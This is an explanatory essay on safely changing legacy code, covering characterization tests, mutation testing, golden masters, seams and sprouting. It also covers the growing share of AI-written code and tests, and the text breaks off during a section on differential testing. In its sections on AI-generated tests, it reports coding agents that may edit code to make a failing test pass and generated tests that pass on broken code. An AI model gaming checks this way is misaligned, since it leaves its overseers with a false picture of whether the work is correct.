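# Characterization tests, Chesterton's fence and the safe modification of code nobody understands

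## How working code comes to be understood by nobody

Legacy code is code that people must keep working and change even though its tests, or the people who understood it, are missing. To avoid breaking it, programmers write characterization tests, which record what the code does whether or not that is what it should do. They then change the code in small steps and rerun the tests after each one. Before deleting a part that looks pointless, many also follow Chesterton's fence, a rule named after the English essayist G. K. Chesterton that nobody should remove a thing until they can say what it is for. The two practices are somewhat in tension, because programmers can write characterization tests for code that nobody can explain, but under Chesterton's rule they must be able to explain code before removing it.

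Projects usually contain far more old code than new code. In *Working Effectively With Legacy Code*, Michael Feathers (2002), a consultant who worked mostly with teams in trouble with large code bases, put the ratio in many projects at 100 to 1 or 1,000 to 1. This was his impression and not a count, but he used it to make the fair complaint that most advice on software design assumes programmers are starting from scratch, which few ever get to do.

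### What a program does and what it should do

A program's behaviour is whatever someone outside it can observe when it runs: the output for each input, the files it writes, the messages it sends and the errors it raises. Its specification is a statement, usually written, of what it should do. Either may differ from what the program's users want.

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of £50 or more, and its program works out the charge like this:

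```
def delivery_charge(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 4
```

The function returns 4 for an order of exactly £50, because 50 is not greater than 50, but the specified charge is 0. A programmer who notices the mistake will want to change `>` to `>=`. But suppose the accounts office noticed it years ago and runs a monthly spreadsheet that refunds £4 to each customer whose order came to exactly £50. If the programmer corrects the code before someone changes the spreadsheet, the program will match its specification, but the shop will start refunding money that customers never paid.

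The example is invented, but the situation is common. Feathers observed that users typically come to depend on a system's current behaviour, and he advised more thorough testing for systems already in use. DaedTech's *Characterization Tests*, a post on a programming blog, makes the stronger claim that once code is live, people arrange their work around it, however odd it is, and forget its original requirements. If that has happened, the behaviour is the only one of the three things that a newcomer can still look up with any confidence.

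A test is code that runs part of a program on chosen inputs and checks the result. The check is an assertion, a statement that must be true for the test to pass, such as `assert delivery_charge(60) == 0`. If `delivery_charge(60)` returns anything other than 0, the test fails and the programmer sees which assertion was false.

A test oracle is whatever tells a tester which output is right. It can be the specification, a person who knows the business, a second program written separately to do the same job, or an earlier version of the same program. For an order of £60, these all give 0. For an order of £50, the specification gives 0 but yesterday's version gives 4, so the tester has to choose. For old code, Feathers chose yesterday's version. He wrote that if the recorded answer later turns out to be wrong, the team can deal with that as a separate issue. TDD MOOC's *Legacy code*, a chapter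 of an online course on testing, also treats the source code as the truth, bugs included.

A regression is a fault that a change introduces into something that used to work. Programmers guard against regressions by keeping their old tests and rerunning them all after every change.

Refactoring means changing the structure of code while keeping its observable behaviour. For example, replacing the number 50 wherever it appears with a named constant such as `FREE_DELIVERY_ABOVE` is refactoring. Changing `>` to `>=` is a smaller edit and arguably a more useful one, but it isn't refactoring because it changes the code's behaviour.

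Most changes to software involve keeping much of its behaviour the same. Drew University's *Notes from Working Effectively with Legacy Code by Michael Feathers* lists Feathers's four reasons for making a change: to add a feature, to fix a bug, to improve the design, or to use fewer resources such as time and memory. Improving the design or saving resources should not alter outward behaviour. A new feature or a bug fix alters a small part of it, and the programmer has to preserve the rest, which is hard when nobody has a list of what the software does.

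### Code without tests, or code that people fear

In ordinary speech "legacy code" means code that someone else left behind. Feathers gives this as the strict definition in the preface to his book *Working Effectively with Legacy Code*, which has the same title as his earlier paper. A company may have acquired the code by buying another company, or the original team may have moved on to other projects. In slang, he adds, the term means tangled code that people have to change but don't really understand. Just Software Solutions' *Review of Working Effectively With Legacy Code by Michael C. Feathers* (2006) similarly describes the traditional picture of legacy code as an old code base with quick fixes layered on earlier ones.

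Feathers's own, much shorter definition of legacy code is code without tests. The code's age and author don't matter, so a team can write new legacy code. He traces the idea to a friend who, when asked how a new client was doing, replied that they were writing legacy code. He argues that without tests, programmers can't quickly find out whether a change broke something, so they don't know whether the code is getting better or worse, however elegant it looks.

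Feathers answers the objection that clear, well-organized code doesn't need tests because a competent reader can see what a change will do. He says that few teams have code that clear throughout, and that even those teams appear to make changes more slowly than teams that also have tests. He bases this on his experience as a consultant and offers no measurements. His case for tests needs only the weaker claim that a programmer cannot count on inheriting such clear code, which requires less evidence.

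Other programmers have adjusted the definition, because a single test is plainly not enough for a large program. The SICPers post *Working Effectively with Legacy Code* prefers "insufficient tests" and asks whether someone who makes a change can be confident of discovering its consequences. Its author sometimes throws a change away because working out what it might have broken would take more effort than the change is worth. Mark Seemann, writing on ploeh blog in November 2025, also writes of adequate testing. He compares a test to an experiment and holds that no universal rule fixes how many tests are adequate, just as none fixes how much evidence a scientific theory needs.

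Fear connects the two definitions. Feathers thought complaints about legacy code came mostly from fear of introducing subtle bugs, and DaedTech likes the definition by tests because it explains why people don't want to touch the code. On this view, tests remove the fear and, with it, most of the problem.

But the definitions differ in two cases. Clear code that its author understands perfectly but has never tested is legacy code for Feathers and for hardly anyone else. The more important case is code that has excellent tests but that nobody can explain. This is legacy code by the common definition but not by Feathers's. The programmer who blogs as Ayende credits Feathers's book with making him write tests rigorously, but he agrees with the common definition here and titled a post *Legacy code with really good tests is still legacy code*.

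### Two ways for the reasons to go missing

In the familiar case, the programmers leave without having written down their reasons. Suppose the delivery program also contains a line that charges £9 for one particular group of islands. Anyone can read what the line does, but nothing in it shows whether the £9 came from a courier's contract that ended long ago, a promise to a large customer, or a typing error. Understanding why a feature is there means knowing what the programmer was responding to, and so what would have been different if those circumstances had been different. The program's instructions don't record this, so the knowledge is lost when the programmers leave unless somebody put it into a comment or a letter.

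Understanding can also be lost while the people stay. Just Software Solutions estimates that six months on another project is enough for an author to forget the details, after which one rushed repair starts the code's decline. DaedTech describes an even faster case, in which a programmer gets a complicated feature working after several all-nighters, has no idea how it works, and resolves never to touch it again. Even so, someone in these cases usually had reasons for at least some of the choices, and a successor can try to recover those reasons by calling the author or finding the old contract.

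When an AI wrote the code, there may be nobody who can explain it. A person describes a goal, the system produces the code, and the person accepts it, perhaps after reading it or only after seeing the tests pass. That person knows what they asked for, but they may not know why the code waits two seconds before retrying or why it sorts a list before filtering it, and no other person ever knew either.

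The best-known figures on how much code is now of this kind come from Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude. According to the company's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's code base in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, a November 2026 report on the documents for Anthropic's stock-market flotation, put Claude's share of contributions to the code base in September at more than 90 per cent. The daily volume of code per engineer, averaged over the three months to the end of September, was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

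Both shares are reported by Anthropic, which sells the product whose output it is counting, and they may not measure the same thing. The May figure covers lines of code that went into production, while the September figure covers "contributions", a word that the prospectus does not define, as Infobae pointed out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). A contribution could be a line or a whole set of changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the rise from 80 to 90 per cent is real growth. Infobae also reported Anthropic's warning that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged the accuracy of the prospectus.

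In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. When the press later reported that this had come true at Anthropic, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed it. Its objection concerned 2025 and does not refute a figure for September 2026, but it is a reason to check what each new percentage counts.

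Outside Anthropic, the shares of AI-written code are lower and just as hard to compare. Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*, cited claims of 75 per cent at Google and 20 to 30 per cent in some Microsoft projects, but warned that some figures cover new code and others cover code that shipped or work that an AI only assisted. On GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, AI agents started more than 40 per cent of pull requests (proposals to change a shared code base) in September 2026, up from 17 per cent in March, according to company data reported by Rojas (2026) in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*.

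These numbers don't measure understanding. An engineer who directs and reviews Claude's work may understand a piece of code very well, and many Anthropic staff think Claude's code is now about as good as their colleagues', judged partly on whether another engineer can understand it and build on it. The difficulty is the volume of code. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated reviewer, itself a version of Claude, now reads proposed changes before they are merged. One employee described "days where everything breaks and I don't understand why". This is only one person's account, but it describes what some researchers call cognitive debt, the gap between how well people understand a system and how well they need to understand it to work on it.

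AI can also help close the gap. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the work would have taken a person two to three days. However, finding the setting that triggers a crash doesn't explain why somebody switched it on.

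### Programs that train models

The jobs in that incident were runs of training programs, and everything above is awkward to apply to them. A training program produces a model, which is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters; a large language model has billions. The data are the examples from which the program sets those numbers. The program runs the model on some of the examples, compares the output with the correct answers, and computes a single number, the loss, that measures the mismatch. The update step then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For one parameter *w*, the simplest rule is new *w* = old *w* − η × slope, where the slope is the rate at which the loss changes as *w* grows, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the shift. Suppose a model multiplies its input by *w*, with *w* = 1, and is given one example whose input is 2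 and whose correct answer is 6. The model outputs 2, so the loss, as a squared error, is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. With η = 0.05, the update moves *w* to 1.8, the model now outputs 3.6, and the loss falls to 5.76. A real program repeats this step many thousands of times. It also uses random numbers, for instance to pick the initial parameters and to shuffle the examples, and the random seed is the number that starts its random-number generator. With another seed, the same code and data generally produce a somewhat different model.

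AI systems already rewrite programs of this kind. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it does not translate into faster training of real models.

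In Feathers's terms, the exercise changes the code to save resources, so the code's behaviour should stay the same, and the correctness checks are the oracle. An engineer who later has to change the faster version inherits a working program and a set of passing checks, but possibly nobody ever knew why the code took that form. Can the engineer change it safely without learning why?

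## Characterization tests record what code does

An engineer in that position can begin with characterization tests, because writing them doesn't require knowing why the program behaves as it does. Michael Feathers coined the name, and his book *Working Effectively with Legacy Code* (2004) gives a recipe for writing them. The blog alvarogarcia7 reproduces the recipe and quotes the belief behind it, that the actual behaviour of almost any legacy system matters more than its intended behaviour.

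Programmers write most tests with an idea of the right answer. Someone who writes `assert delivery_charge(60) == 0` has read the delivery policy, or thinks they remember it. A programmer facing unfamiliar code may not know what the result should be, so Feathers's method takes the expected value from what the code returns.

### Feathers's five steps

1. Get a piece of the code running in a test harness, a small program that calls the piece on its own and reports what happens.
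2. Write an assertion that is certain to fail.
3. Run the test and read the real behaviour off the failure message.
4. Change the assertion so that it expects that behaviour.
5. Repeat with another input.

The first step is usually the hardest because old code often won't run without a database or much of the surrounding program. The programmer has to break those connections before a test can call the code.

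In *Characterization Testing*, Feathers demonstrates the other steps on a short Java function, `formatText`, which seems to remove web-page tags from text. He names his test `x` because he doesn't yet know what the function will do, and sets the expected value to `null`, meaning no value. The failure message shows that the function returned "plain text". He pastes that string into the assertion and renames the test `doesNotChangeUntaggedText`.

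He admits that this feels like cheating, since the programmer hasn't thought about what the right answer is. But a programmer who tried to predict this function's output would probably get some of it wrong. If you trace the code by hand, it turns `<b>x</b>y` into `x`. The function skips a fixed four characters when it reaches the slash in a closing tag, which is one too many here, so the y disappears. A programmer following the recipe doesn't have to foresee this, only to try an input that triggers it.

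The failing assertion makes the test print the output, and it also proves that the test can fail. Mark Seemann, on ploeh blog, says that programmers write tautological assertions surprisingly often. A tautological assertion passes whatever the code does, like this one:

```
expected = late_fee(200, 14)
assert late_fee(200, 14) == expected
```

The test compares the function with itself, so it would pass whatever the fee was. Seemann therefore has the programmer predict that a new test will fail. If it passes instead, something is probably wrong with the test.

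He is still a little uneasy about the fourth step, because a programmer who edits a test to make it pass could replace a working assertion with a tautology. So after he writes the assertion he believes is correct and sees it pass, he sometimes breaks the code on purpose to check that the test fails, then restores the code and runs the test again.

One of Seemann's tests covered a method that updates restaurant bookings. It had three assertions: the database holds the new booking, the program sends a confirmation, and it doesn't send the extra notice meant for customers who change their email address. He had to break the code in a different way to make each assertion fail. For the last one, he disabled half of a condition, so the extra notice went out even when the customer had changed only a name. Each time, he checked that the failure came from the exact line he expected.

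Seemann's variation requires the programmer to have a correct value in mind. Seemann had one because he had written that code himself. Someone new to the code can use Feathers's recipe to find the value and then sabotage the code once to check the finished test.

### A late fee with an unexplained branch

Suppose a lender's program contains this function:

```
def late_fee(balance, days):
    if days == 30:
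        return 0
    weeks = days // 7
    return balance * 0.02 * weeks
```

The `//` operator divides and drops the remainder, so the fee is 2 per cent of the balance for each full week. But a customer who is exactly 30 days late pays nothing, and nobody at the company can say why. The branch might implement a promise to customers, work around a fault in the monthly billing run, or be left over from debugging.

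A programmer who has not yet studied the function picks a balance of 200 and a delay of 14 days, and writes `assert late_fee(200, 14) == None`. The test fails, and the message shows that the function returned 8. The programmer replaces `None`, Python's word for no value, with 8. The same procedure gives 4 for 7 days and 16 for 31 days, which is four full weeks with three days left over:

```
assert late_fee(200, 7) == 4
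assert late_fee(200, 14) == 8
assert late_fee(200, 31) == 16
```

All three tests pass and fit the simple rule of 2 per cent per full week. If the programmer now simplified the function to match that rule, they would remove the special branch and the tests would still pass.

A coverage tool helps here by recording which lines run during the tests. It would show that three of the four lines inside the function ran and that `return 0` never did. Branch coverage, which counts the outcomes of each decision, would show that only one of two outcomes occurred. To reach `return 0`, the programmer has to test a value of 30 days. The dummy assertion fails, the message shows 0, and the programmer adds `assert late_fee(200, 30) == 0` to the tests.

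The report reveals the branch only because the branch has a line to itself. Another programmer might have written the whole function like this:

```
return balance * 0.02 * (days // 7) * (days != 30)
```

Python treats a true comparison as 1 and a false one as 0, so this line gives the same fees. Any test runs the whole line, so the report shows complete coverage after one test at 14 days. The programmer would still find the oddity by running the function for every delay from 0 to 60 days, because the fees for days 28 to 31 are 16, 16, 0 and 16. This takes little effort, since the code supplies all 61 expected values.

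### Measuring the tests with deliberate faults

Even complete coverage proves little, because a test can run every line without checking the results. If the programmer deleted everything after the function call in each of the four assertions, the coverage report would hardly change. Understand Legacy Code's *What's the difference between Regression Tests, Characterization Tests, and Approval Tests?* recommends using coverage to find what the tests have missed, then deliberately introducing bugs to confirm that at least one test fails.

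Mutation testing automates this kind of sabotage. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. A test that fails on a mutant "kills" it, and the mutation score is the percentage of mutants killed. The table gives the fees that some mutants of `late_fee` produce on a balance of 200.

| Change to the code | 7 days | 14 days | 31 days | 30 days |
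| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| `0.02` becomes `0.03` | 6 | 12 | 24 | 0 |
| `// 7` becomes `/ 7` | 4 | 8 | 17.71 | 0 |
| `== 30` becomes `>= 30` | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| `== 30` becomes `== 29` | 4 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Special branch deleted | 4 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| `balance` becomes `200` | 4 | 8 | 16 | 0 |

The tests at 7, 14 and 31 days kill the three mutants listed after the unchanged program. Only the test at 30 days kills the mutant that moves the special case to day 29 and the one that deletes it. The last mutant ignores the customer's balance and survives all four tests because they all use a balance of 200. A fifth test, with a balance of 100 and a delay of 14 days, expects 4 and kills it.

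A test kills a mutant only if it runs the altered line, the alteration changes some value, and the changed value reaches an assertion. Coverage measures only whether the line ran. The tests at 7 and 14 days both run the line in which `/` has replaced `//`, but 7 and 14 are multiples of 7, so the two operators give equal results. A test at 31 days exposes the mutant because 31 is not a multiple of 7.

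Some mutants behave exactly like the original code, so no test can kill them. If the tool moves the line that computes `weeks` above the `if`, every fee stays the same, and a person has to notice that the surviving mutant is harmless. These checks, and the time it takes to rerun all the tests for every mutant, have limited the use of mutation testing. A high score also shows only how well the tests detect changes in the code's present behaviour. If the 30-day branch is a mistake, tests with a perfect score will fail when someone corrects it.

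### Specification tests, snapshots and golden masters

A specification test takes its expected output from the specification. If the lender's contract specifies 2 per cent per full week without exceptions, the specification test for 30 days expects 16 and fails, while the characterization test expects the 0 that the code returns and passes. The two assertions differ only in that number, and a later reader can't tell where it came from, so programmers who keep both kinds of test should label them.

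Both kinds can serve as regression tests, because that name refers only to keeping a test and rerunning it after each change.

A golden master is a stored copy of a program's whole output, such as a file of all 61 late fees or a complete set of invoices, that programmers compare with later output. The name comes from the music industry, where a master is the recording used to make copies. In an approval test, a person reads the stored output and approves it before it becomes the standard. A snapshot test works the same way, except that the testing tool saves the output automatically. Facebook's tool Jest made snapshot tests popular.

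Understand Legacy Code regards all of these as one technique with different names. It prefers "approval test", because the word implies that a person accepted the behaviour and may change their mind. It also complains that Jest users often reach a point where they update failing snapshots without understanding what changed. Large stored outputs encourage that habit, though Jest itself isn't to blame. A failure of `late_fee(200, 30) == 0` shows the input and the result, but when 400 lines of an invoice file differ, accepting the new file is much easier than reading it.

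### When the recorded behaviour looks like a bug

Feathers shows a passing test in which `formatText("<>")` returns an empty text, and asks whether it reveals a bug. He calls this a trick question, because the answer depends on how people use the function. His book advises programmers to keep such a test, mark it as suspicious, and find out what effect a correction would have. For the late fee, that might look like this:

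```
def test_no_fee_at_exactly_30_days():
    # SUSPICIOUS: 29 and 31 days both give 16. Ask billing.
    assert late_fee(200, 30) == 0
```

The test is worth keeping even though it may seem to make a mistake official, because without it a later change could alter the fee without anyone noticing. Correcting the code on the spot would hide a change of behaviour inside work that was only supposed to record it. Feathers learned the danger of such fixes when he first started programming. He fixed a bug as asked, and users complained because they relied on the old behaviour and considered it a feature. He says that many of the people he talks to have had the same experience.

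If the billing department confirms that the 30-day exemption is a mistake, the programmer can update the code and the assertion together, separately from any other change. The test then checks for 16 because somebody decided that 16 is right, which makes it a specification test.

### Clocks and random numbers

Recording works only if the same inputs produce the same output every time. Suppose the lender's program calculates the delay itself by subtracting the due date from today's date. A test that records a fee of 8 this week will fail next week, when the bill is seven days more overdue, even though the code hasn't changed. The cleanest fix is to make today's date an input, so the test can always supply the same date. If that change seems too risky without tests, the programmer may be able to substitute a fixed clock while the test runs.

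Sometimes the date matters only because the program prints it. The test can then scrub the output by replacing the date with a fixed marker before the comparison. Understand Legacy Code gives the example of a supermarket receipt whose stored copy reads `Receipt date: [date]`. A scrubbed test can no longer detect a wrong date, and if a programmer has to scrub half of the output, the test doesn't record much.

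Tests of code that uses random numbers usually fix the seed, so that a program that draws a prize winner picks the same name on every run. But the name also depends on how many random numbers the program has already used. If a programmer adds an unrelated random choice before the draw, the program picks a different winner and the test fails, even though the draw is just as fair. It therefore helps to add an assertion that holds for every seed, such as that the winner had bought a ticket.

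### Tools that record outputs automatically

A tool can automate most of Feathers's recipe, because nobody has to know the right answer. The tool calls the code with many inputs, records each result and writes an assertion for it. Agitar, a software company, sold such a tool for Java in the 2000s. Randoop, which researchers published in 2007, builds sequences of calls at random and uses the outcome of each to decide what to try next.

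EvoSuite, from 2011, searches for tests that cover as much of the code as possible. It measures how close each test came to reaching an untried branch. For the late fee, it would score a test at 29 days above one at 14, and the search would move towards 30. A purely random tool might take a long time to try exactly 30 days.

These tools have no information about which results people rely on, so they record accidental as well as intended behaviour. When one of their tests fails after a change, a maintainer has to work out whether the change did harm or the test had recorded something nobody needs. A name like `doesNotChangeUntaggedText` helps with that decision, unlike a generated name such as `test417`. Feathers often renamed his tests as he came to understand the code better, a step that maintainers miss when they let a tool write the tests.

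Newer tools add a language model. In *UnitTenX*, Charalambous, Coelho and colleagues (2025) combined OpenAI's GPT-4o with a program that searches C code mathematically for inputs that would crash it. They tried this on 202 functions of djbdns, an old program that looks up internet addresses. The system produced tests that compiled for 199 of the functions, after working through 982 compilation errors. It also found 118 tests that crashed and kept them as comments, so developers had a record of the dangerous inputs.

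This shows that a machine can get tests running on old code, which is the hard first step. It is weaker evidence that the tests were good. Charalambous and colleagues report that they could measure coverage for 186 functions, but that doesn't mean coverage was high, and the quality ratings came from the language model itself. Those ratings rose for a third of the functions, with no significant link to the number of revision rounds.

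### Tests that a language model writes from the source

A language model that can't run the code has to read the source, predict what the code will return, and use that prediction as the test's expected output. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (Haroon, Khan and Gulzar, March 2026) tested how well this works when the code differs slightly from a familiar version.

The researchers took short, self-contained Java and Python programs from a public collection, Project CodeNet, and asked eight models to write tests for them. For each model, they kept only the programs on which all of its tests passed. They then altered each program in up to 14 ways, producing 22,374 variants. Some alterations changed the program's behaviour, usually by editing one line, for instance by turning a plus into a minus or stopping a loop one step early. Others, such as an empty `else` branch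 or a misleading variable name, left the behaviour unchanged. The researchers gave each altered program to a fresh session of the model, which had not seen the original, and instructed it to write tests that would pass on the altered program.

When the alteration changed the program's behaviour, the average pass rate fell from 100 to 66.5 per cent and branch coverage from 76 to 61 per cent. Haroon and colleagues then ran the 23,977 failing tests on the original programs, where 23,737 of them, or 99 per cent, passed while running the line that had been changed. So the models had mostly written tests that were correct for the original program, not for the altered one they had been given.

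One of the programs reads a number *n* and then *n* strings, and prints how many of the strings are distinct. The altered version ignores the last string because it stops after *n* − 1. GPT-5.2 wrote a test that supplies ten distinct strings and expects 10, but the altered program prints 9. A programmer following Feathers's recipe would have written a dummy expected value, read the 9 in the failure message and recorded it in the test, perhaps with a note that it looked suspicious.

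Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models rely on patterns from their training. Their evidence fits that explanation, but it also fits a model that infers the programmer's intent from the rest of the program and treats the odd line as a mistake. In real work, a test based on that inference might expose a bug, but it is useless as a characterization test because it records what the program probably should do. The instructions had asked for tests that pass on the existing code.

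Alterations that left the behaviour unchanged also lowered the pass rate, to 79 per cent. This figure is harder to interpret, because Haroon and colleagues had set the baseline at 100 per cent by discarding every program on which a model made a mistake. A second attempt at the unaltered programs might also have fallen short of 100 per cent. The finding about the failing tests is more reliable, since it comes from running the same tests on both versions.

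The models also differed a great deal. When behaviour changed, the pass rate was 82.9 per cent for GPT-5 Mini, 56.2 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 40.7 per cent for NVIDIA's small Nemotron-3-Nano. The study's newest models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, date from early 2026 and the rest from 2025, so the percentages probably understate what later models can do.

For anyone who wants characterization tests, the set-up matters more than the percentages. The models got a second attempt only if their tests didn't compile, and they were never shown a failure message reporting 9 where they had written 10. Willison (2026) points out that coding agents, language models with access to tools, can run the code they produce and revise it. An agent can therefore follow Feathers's recipe literally. Whoever runs the agent should forbid it to edit the program while it writes the tests, or it may make the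 failing test pass by "repairing" the loop.

### When one AI writes both the code and the tests

Zilberfeld (2026), in *Why AI Unit Tests Pass But Code Is Broken*, describes generated tests that pass on broken code because the model took the expected value from the code. Feathers tells programmers to get expected values this way, which is good advice for old code that people already depend on. But nobody yet depends on code that an agent wrote an hour ago, and a test that only records what that code does gives no reason to think it is correct.

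Tests also help little if the agent writes them from its own reading of the requirements. Suppose it misreads the lender's rule as saying that fees stop from day 30. It will write `>= 30` in the program and a test that expects a fee of 0 at 31 days, and the test will pass. Fowler (2026) warned in November, in *Recent Changes*, the news page of a software design site, that developers risk losing the assurance that tests protect them against such errors when AI agents write both the program and the tests.

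Checking the tests carefully removes some of the risk. In *critiquing tests* (blog.ploeh.dk, 2026), Seemann favours generating tests in languages with strong type checkers and treating every warning from code-analysis tools as an error. These measures catch malformed tests, but they don't catch a well-formed assertion that expects the wrong number, such as 10 instead of 9. Human reviewers could catch that mistake, but in *ai generated tests as ceremony* (blog.ploeh.dk, 2026) Seemann cautions that effective review takes concentrated effort, not a quick scan of dozens of files.

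Deliberate faults seem to be a better check. *Before You Scale AI-Written Testing* (2026), a trade-blog evaluation from August, compared sets of tests that AI agents had written. The evaluators could identify the stronger set only by running both sets against versions of the program that they knew to be broken. Counting the tests, judging the quality of their code and seeing them pass did not reveal which set was stronger. Detailed written specifications did no better than one-line criteria at catching the planted bugs. This is one evaluation by people in the testing business, but the result is what one would expect from the mutants of `late_fee`.

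The expected output can also come from something that the AI didn't write. DDD Europe's *AI-generated end-to-end API tests, with Cyrille Martraire and Olivier Penhoat* (2026) describes a company that was moving a ticketing system, which handled €500 million of revenue a month, to a new platform. The team trusted the old system after years of use, so they compared its responses with those of the new one. The two systems used quite different formats, and the team used AI to translate between them. In their first version, a model made every comparison afresh. Each test took four to five minutes and cost about a euro, and around a fifth of the runs failed unpredictably. Like a test that reads the clock, such a test can give a different result when the program hasn't changed.

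In *Tests as data* (2026), Matteo Vaccari proposes keeping the expected values where people can read them and agents can't quietly alter them. In Fowler's summary, developers become the customers of the AI that writes their code, so the tests that matter most are those a customer would recognize, and these are easier to protect as data. For the late fee, this would be a table with columns for balance, days and fee. Someone in billing who has never read a program could object to the row "200, 30, 0".

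This works best when such a person exists. With old code, perhaps nobody in the billing department knows what a customer who is 30 days late should pay. A programmer can still use the row to detect that a change has altered the fee, but not to decide whether the lender should keep charging nothing.

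## Changing code under test, and what a passing suite shows

Programmers write characterization tests for old code because they want to change it. Suppose the lender now decides that no late fee may exceed £25. The function `late_fee` has five tests, but the code that charges the fee has none:

```
class OverdueRun:
    def process(self, account, today):
        days = (today - account.due_date).days
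        fee = late_fee(account.balance, days)
        if fee > 0:
            bank.debit(account.number, fee)
```

In TDD MOOC's summary, Feathers's procedure for such a change is to find the code to change, decide where a test could observe the effects, break any dependencies that get in the way, write characterization tests, make the change, and then refactor.

The cap belongs somewhere between the calculation and the debit, so the place to change is easy to find. The result is harder to observe, because `process` returns nothing a test could check and its only effect is to take money out of a customer's bank account. The programmer needs a way to run it without contacting the bank.

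### Breaking a dependency at a seam

A seam is a place where a programmer can alter a program's behaviour without editing the code at that place. One way to create a seam is a technique with the name Extract and Override Call. The programmer moves the awkward line into a method of its own:

```
        if fee > 0:
            self.debit(account.number, fee)

    def debit(self, number, fee):
        bank.debit(number, fee)
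```

The tests then use a variant of the class that inherits `process` unchanged but replaces `debit`:

```
class TestableRun(OverdueRun):
    def __init__(self):
        self.debits = []

    def debit(self, number, fee):
        self.debits.append((number, fee))
```

The seam is the call to `self.debit` in `process`. When `process` makes that call, the variant adds an entry to a list instead of contacting the bank. A test can now process an account with a balance of £500 that is 31 days overdue, and record that the list contains one debit of £40. In C, programmers can do something similar by linking the program to a fake version of a library at build time.

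The programmer wants tests in order to edit the code safely, but has to edit the code to test it. TDD MOOC recommends making only minimal, safe edits at this stage and accepting that the design may get worse for a while. Many code editors can also extract a method automatically, which avoids typing mistakes.

But those commands have faults too. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues, 2026) collects 226 reported bugs in the refactoring commands of three Java editors. In 185 cases the resulting program didn't compile, so the programmer would notice at once. In the other 41 it compiled but behaved differently from the original. One of these involved an extraction much like the one above. The original program printed the first item of a list only if a condition was true. The editor moved both the condition and the print statement into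 a new method, and passed it the first item as an argument. Java evaluates arguments before it enters a method, so the new program tried to read the first item even when the condition was false, and crashed because the list was empty.

### Which tests should fail

Once the tests exist, the programmer makes one small edit at a time and reruns them. If a test fails, the last edit is the most likely cause, and undoing it takes a minute.

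During refactoring, no test should fail. When a change is meant to alter behaviour, the programmer should predict which tests will fail before running them. The five tests of `late_fee` expect fees of 4, 8, 16, 0 and 4, all below the £25 cap, so they should still pass. Only the test that records the £40 debit should fail, and the programmer then changes its expected value to 25. If nothing fails, the new cap isn't taking effect. If another test also fails, either the edit was wrong or two parts of the code are connected in a way the programmer didn't know about.

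Programmers have to predict how an edit will affect the tests before they run them. Someone who runs the tests, sees six failures and updates the six expected values will end up with a passing suite whatever the edit did. For the same reason, TDD MOOC recommends starting a bug fix with a test that reproduces the bug. The programmer sees the test fail, fixes the bug and sees the test pass.

Some refactorings break tests. *SemaDiff* (2026) gives the example of renaming a method from `getTokenList` to `getTokenLst`, which stops any test that calls the old name from compiling. The programmer has to edit those tests, but should change only the name. If an expected value has to change too, the code change wasn't a refactoring.

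A passing suite doesn't show that a refactoring achieved its purpose, because unchanged code would pass too. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 70 refactoring tasks and scored the results with tests and a checklist, which included whether the agent had removed the definitions it replaced. Every model would have passed 60 to 80 per cent of the tasks on the tests alone, but the best score on the tests and checklist together was 49 per cent.

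### Adding new code without touching the old

Sometimes a change is due on Friday but getting the old code under test would take weeks. Feathers offers two ways to limit the risk, which he calls sprouting and wrapping.

To sprout, the programmer writes the new behaviour as a separate function, tests it thoroughly, and adds a single call to it from the old code:

```
def capped(fee):
    return min(fee, 25)
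```

In `process`, the line that computes the fee becomes `fee = capped(late_fee(account.balance, days))`. The old code is no better tested than before, but the programmer has edited only one line of it.

To wrap, the programmer renames the old function and gives its former name to a new one that calls it:

```
def late_fee(balance, days):
    return min(uncapped_late_fee(balance, days), 25)
```

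Sprouting applies the cap only where the programmer inserted the call, while wrapping applies it for every caller of `late_fee`. That is convenient if the cap should apply everywhere, but harmful if, say, the year-end report uses the same function to recompute fees from before the cap existed. Wrapping therefore requires some knowledge of what calls the function, though not of how it works.

According to TDD MOOC, new, tested code added this way will gradually form "oases of safe areas" in the parts of the program that change most. But the old code remains. After the cap is added, a customer who is exactly 30 days late still pays nothing, and nobody knows why. If programmers sprout and wrap for ten years without returning to the old code, the next person has to read through ten layers to find that branch.

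### Running both versions on live traffic

Differential testing means running the old and new versions on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. GitHub wrote a library called Scientist that does this in a system while people are using it. According to InfoQ (2016), the idea came from an engineer who was trying to refactor a very complex part of GitHub's API.

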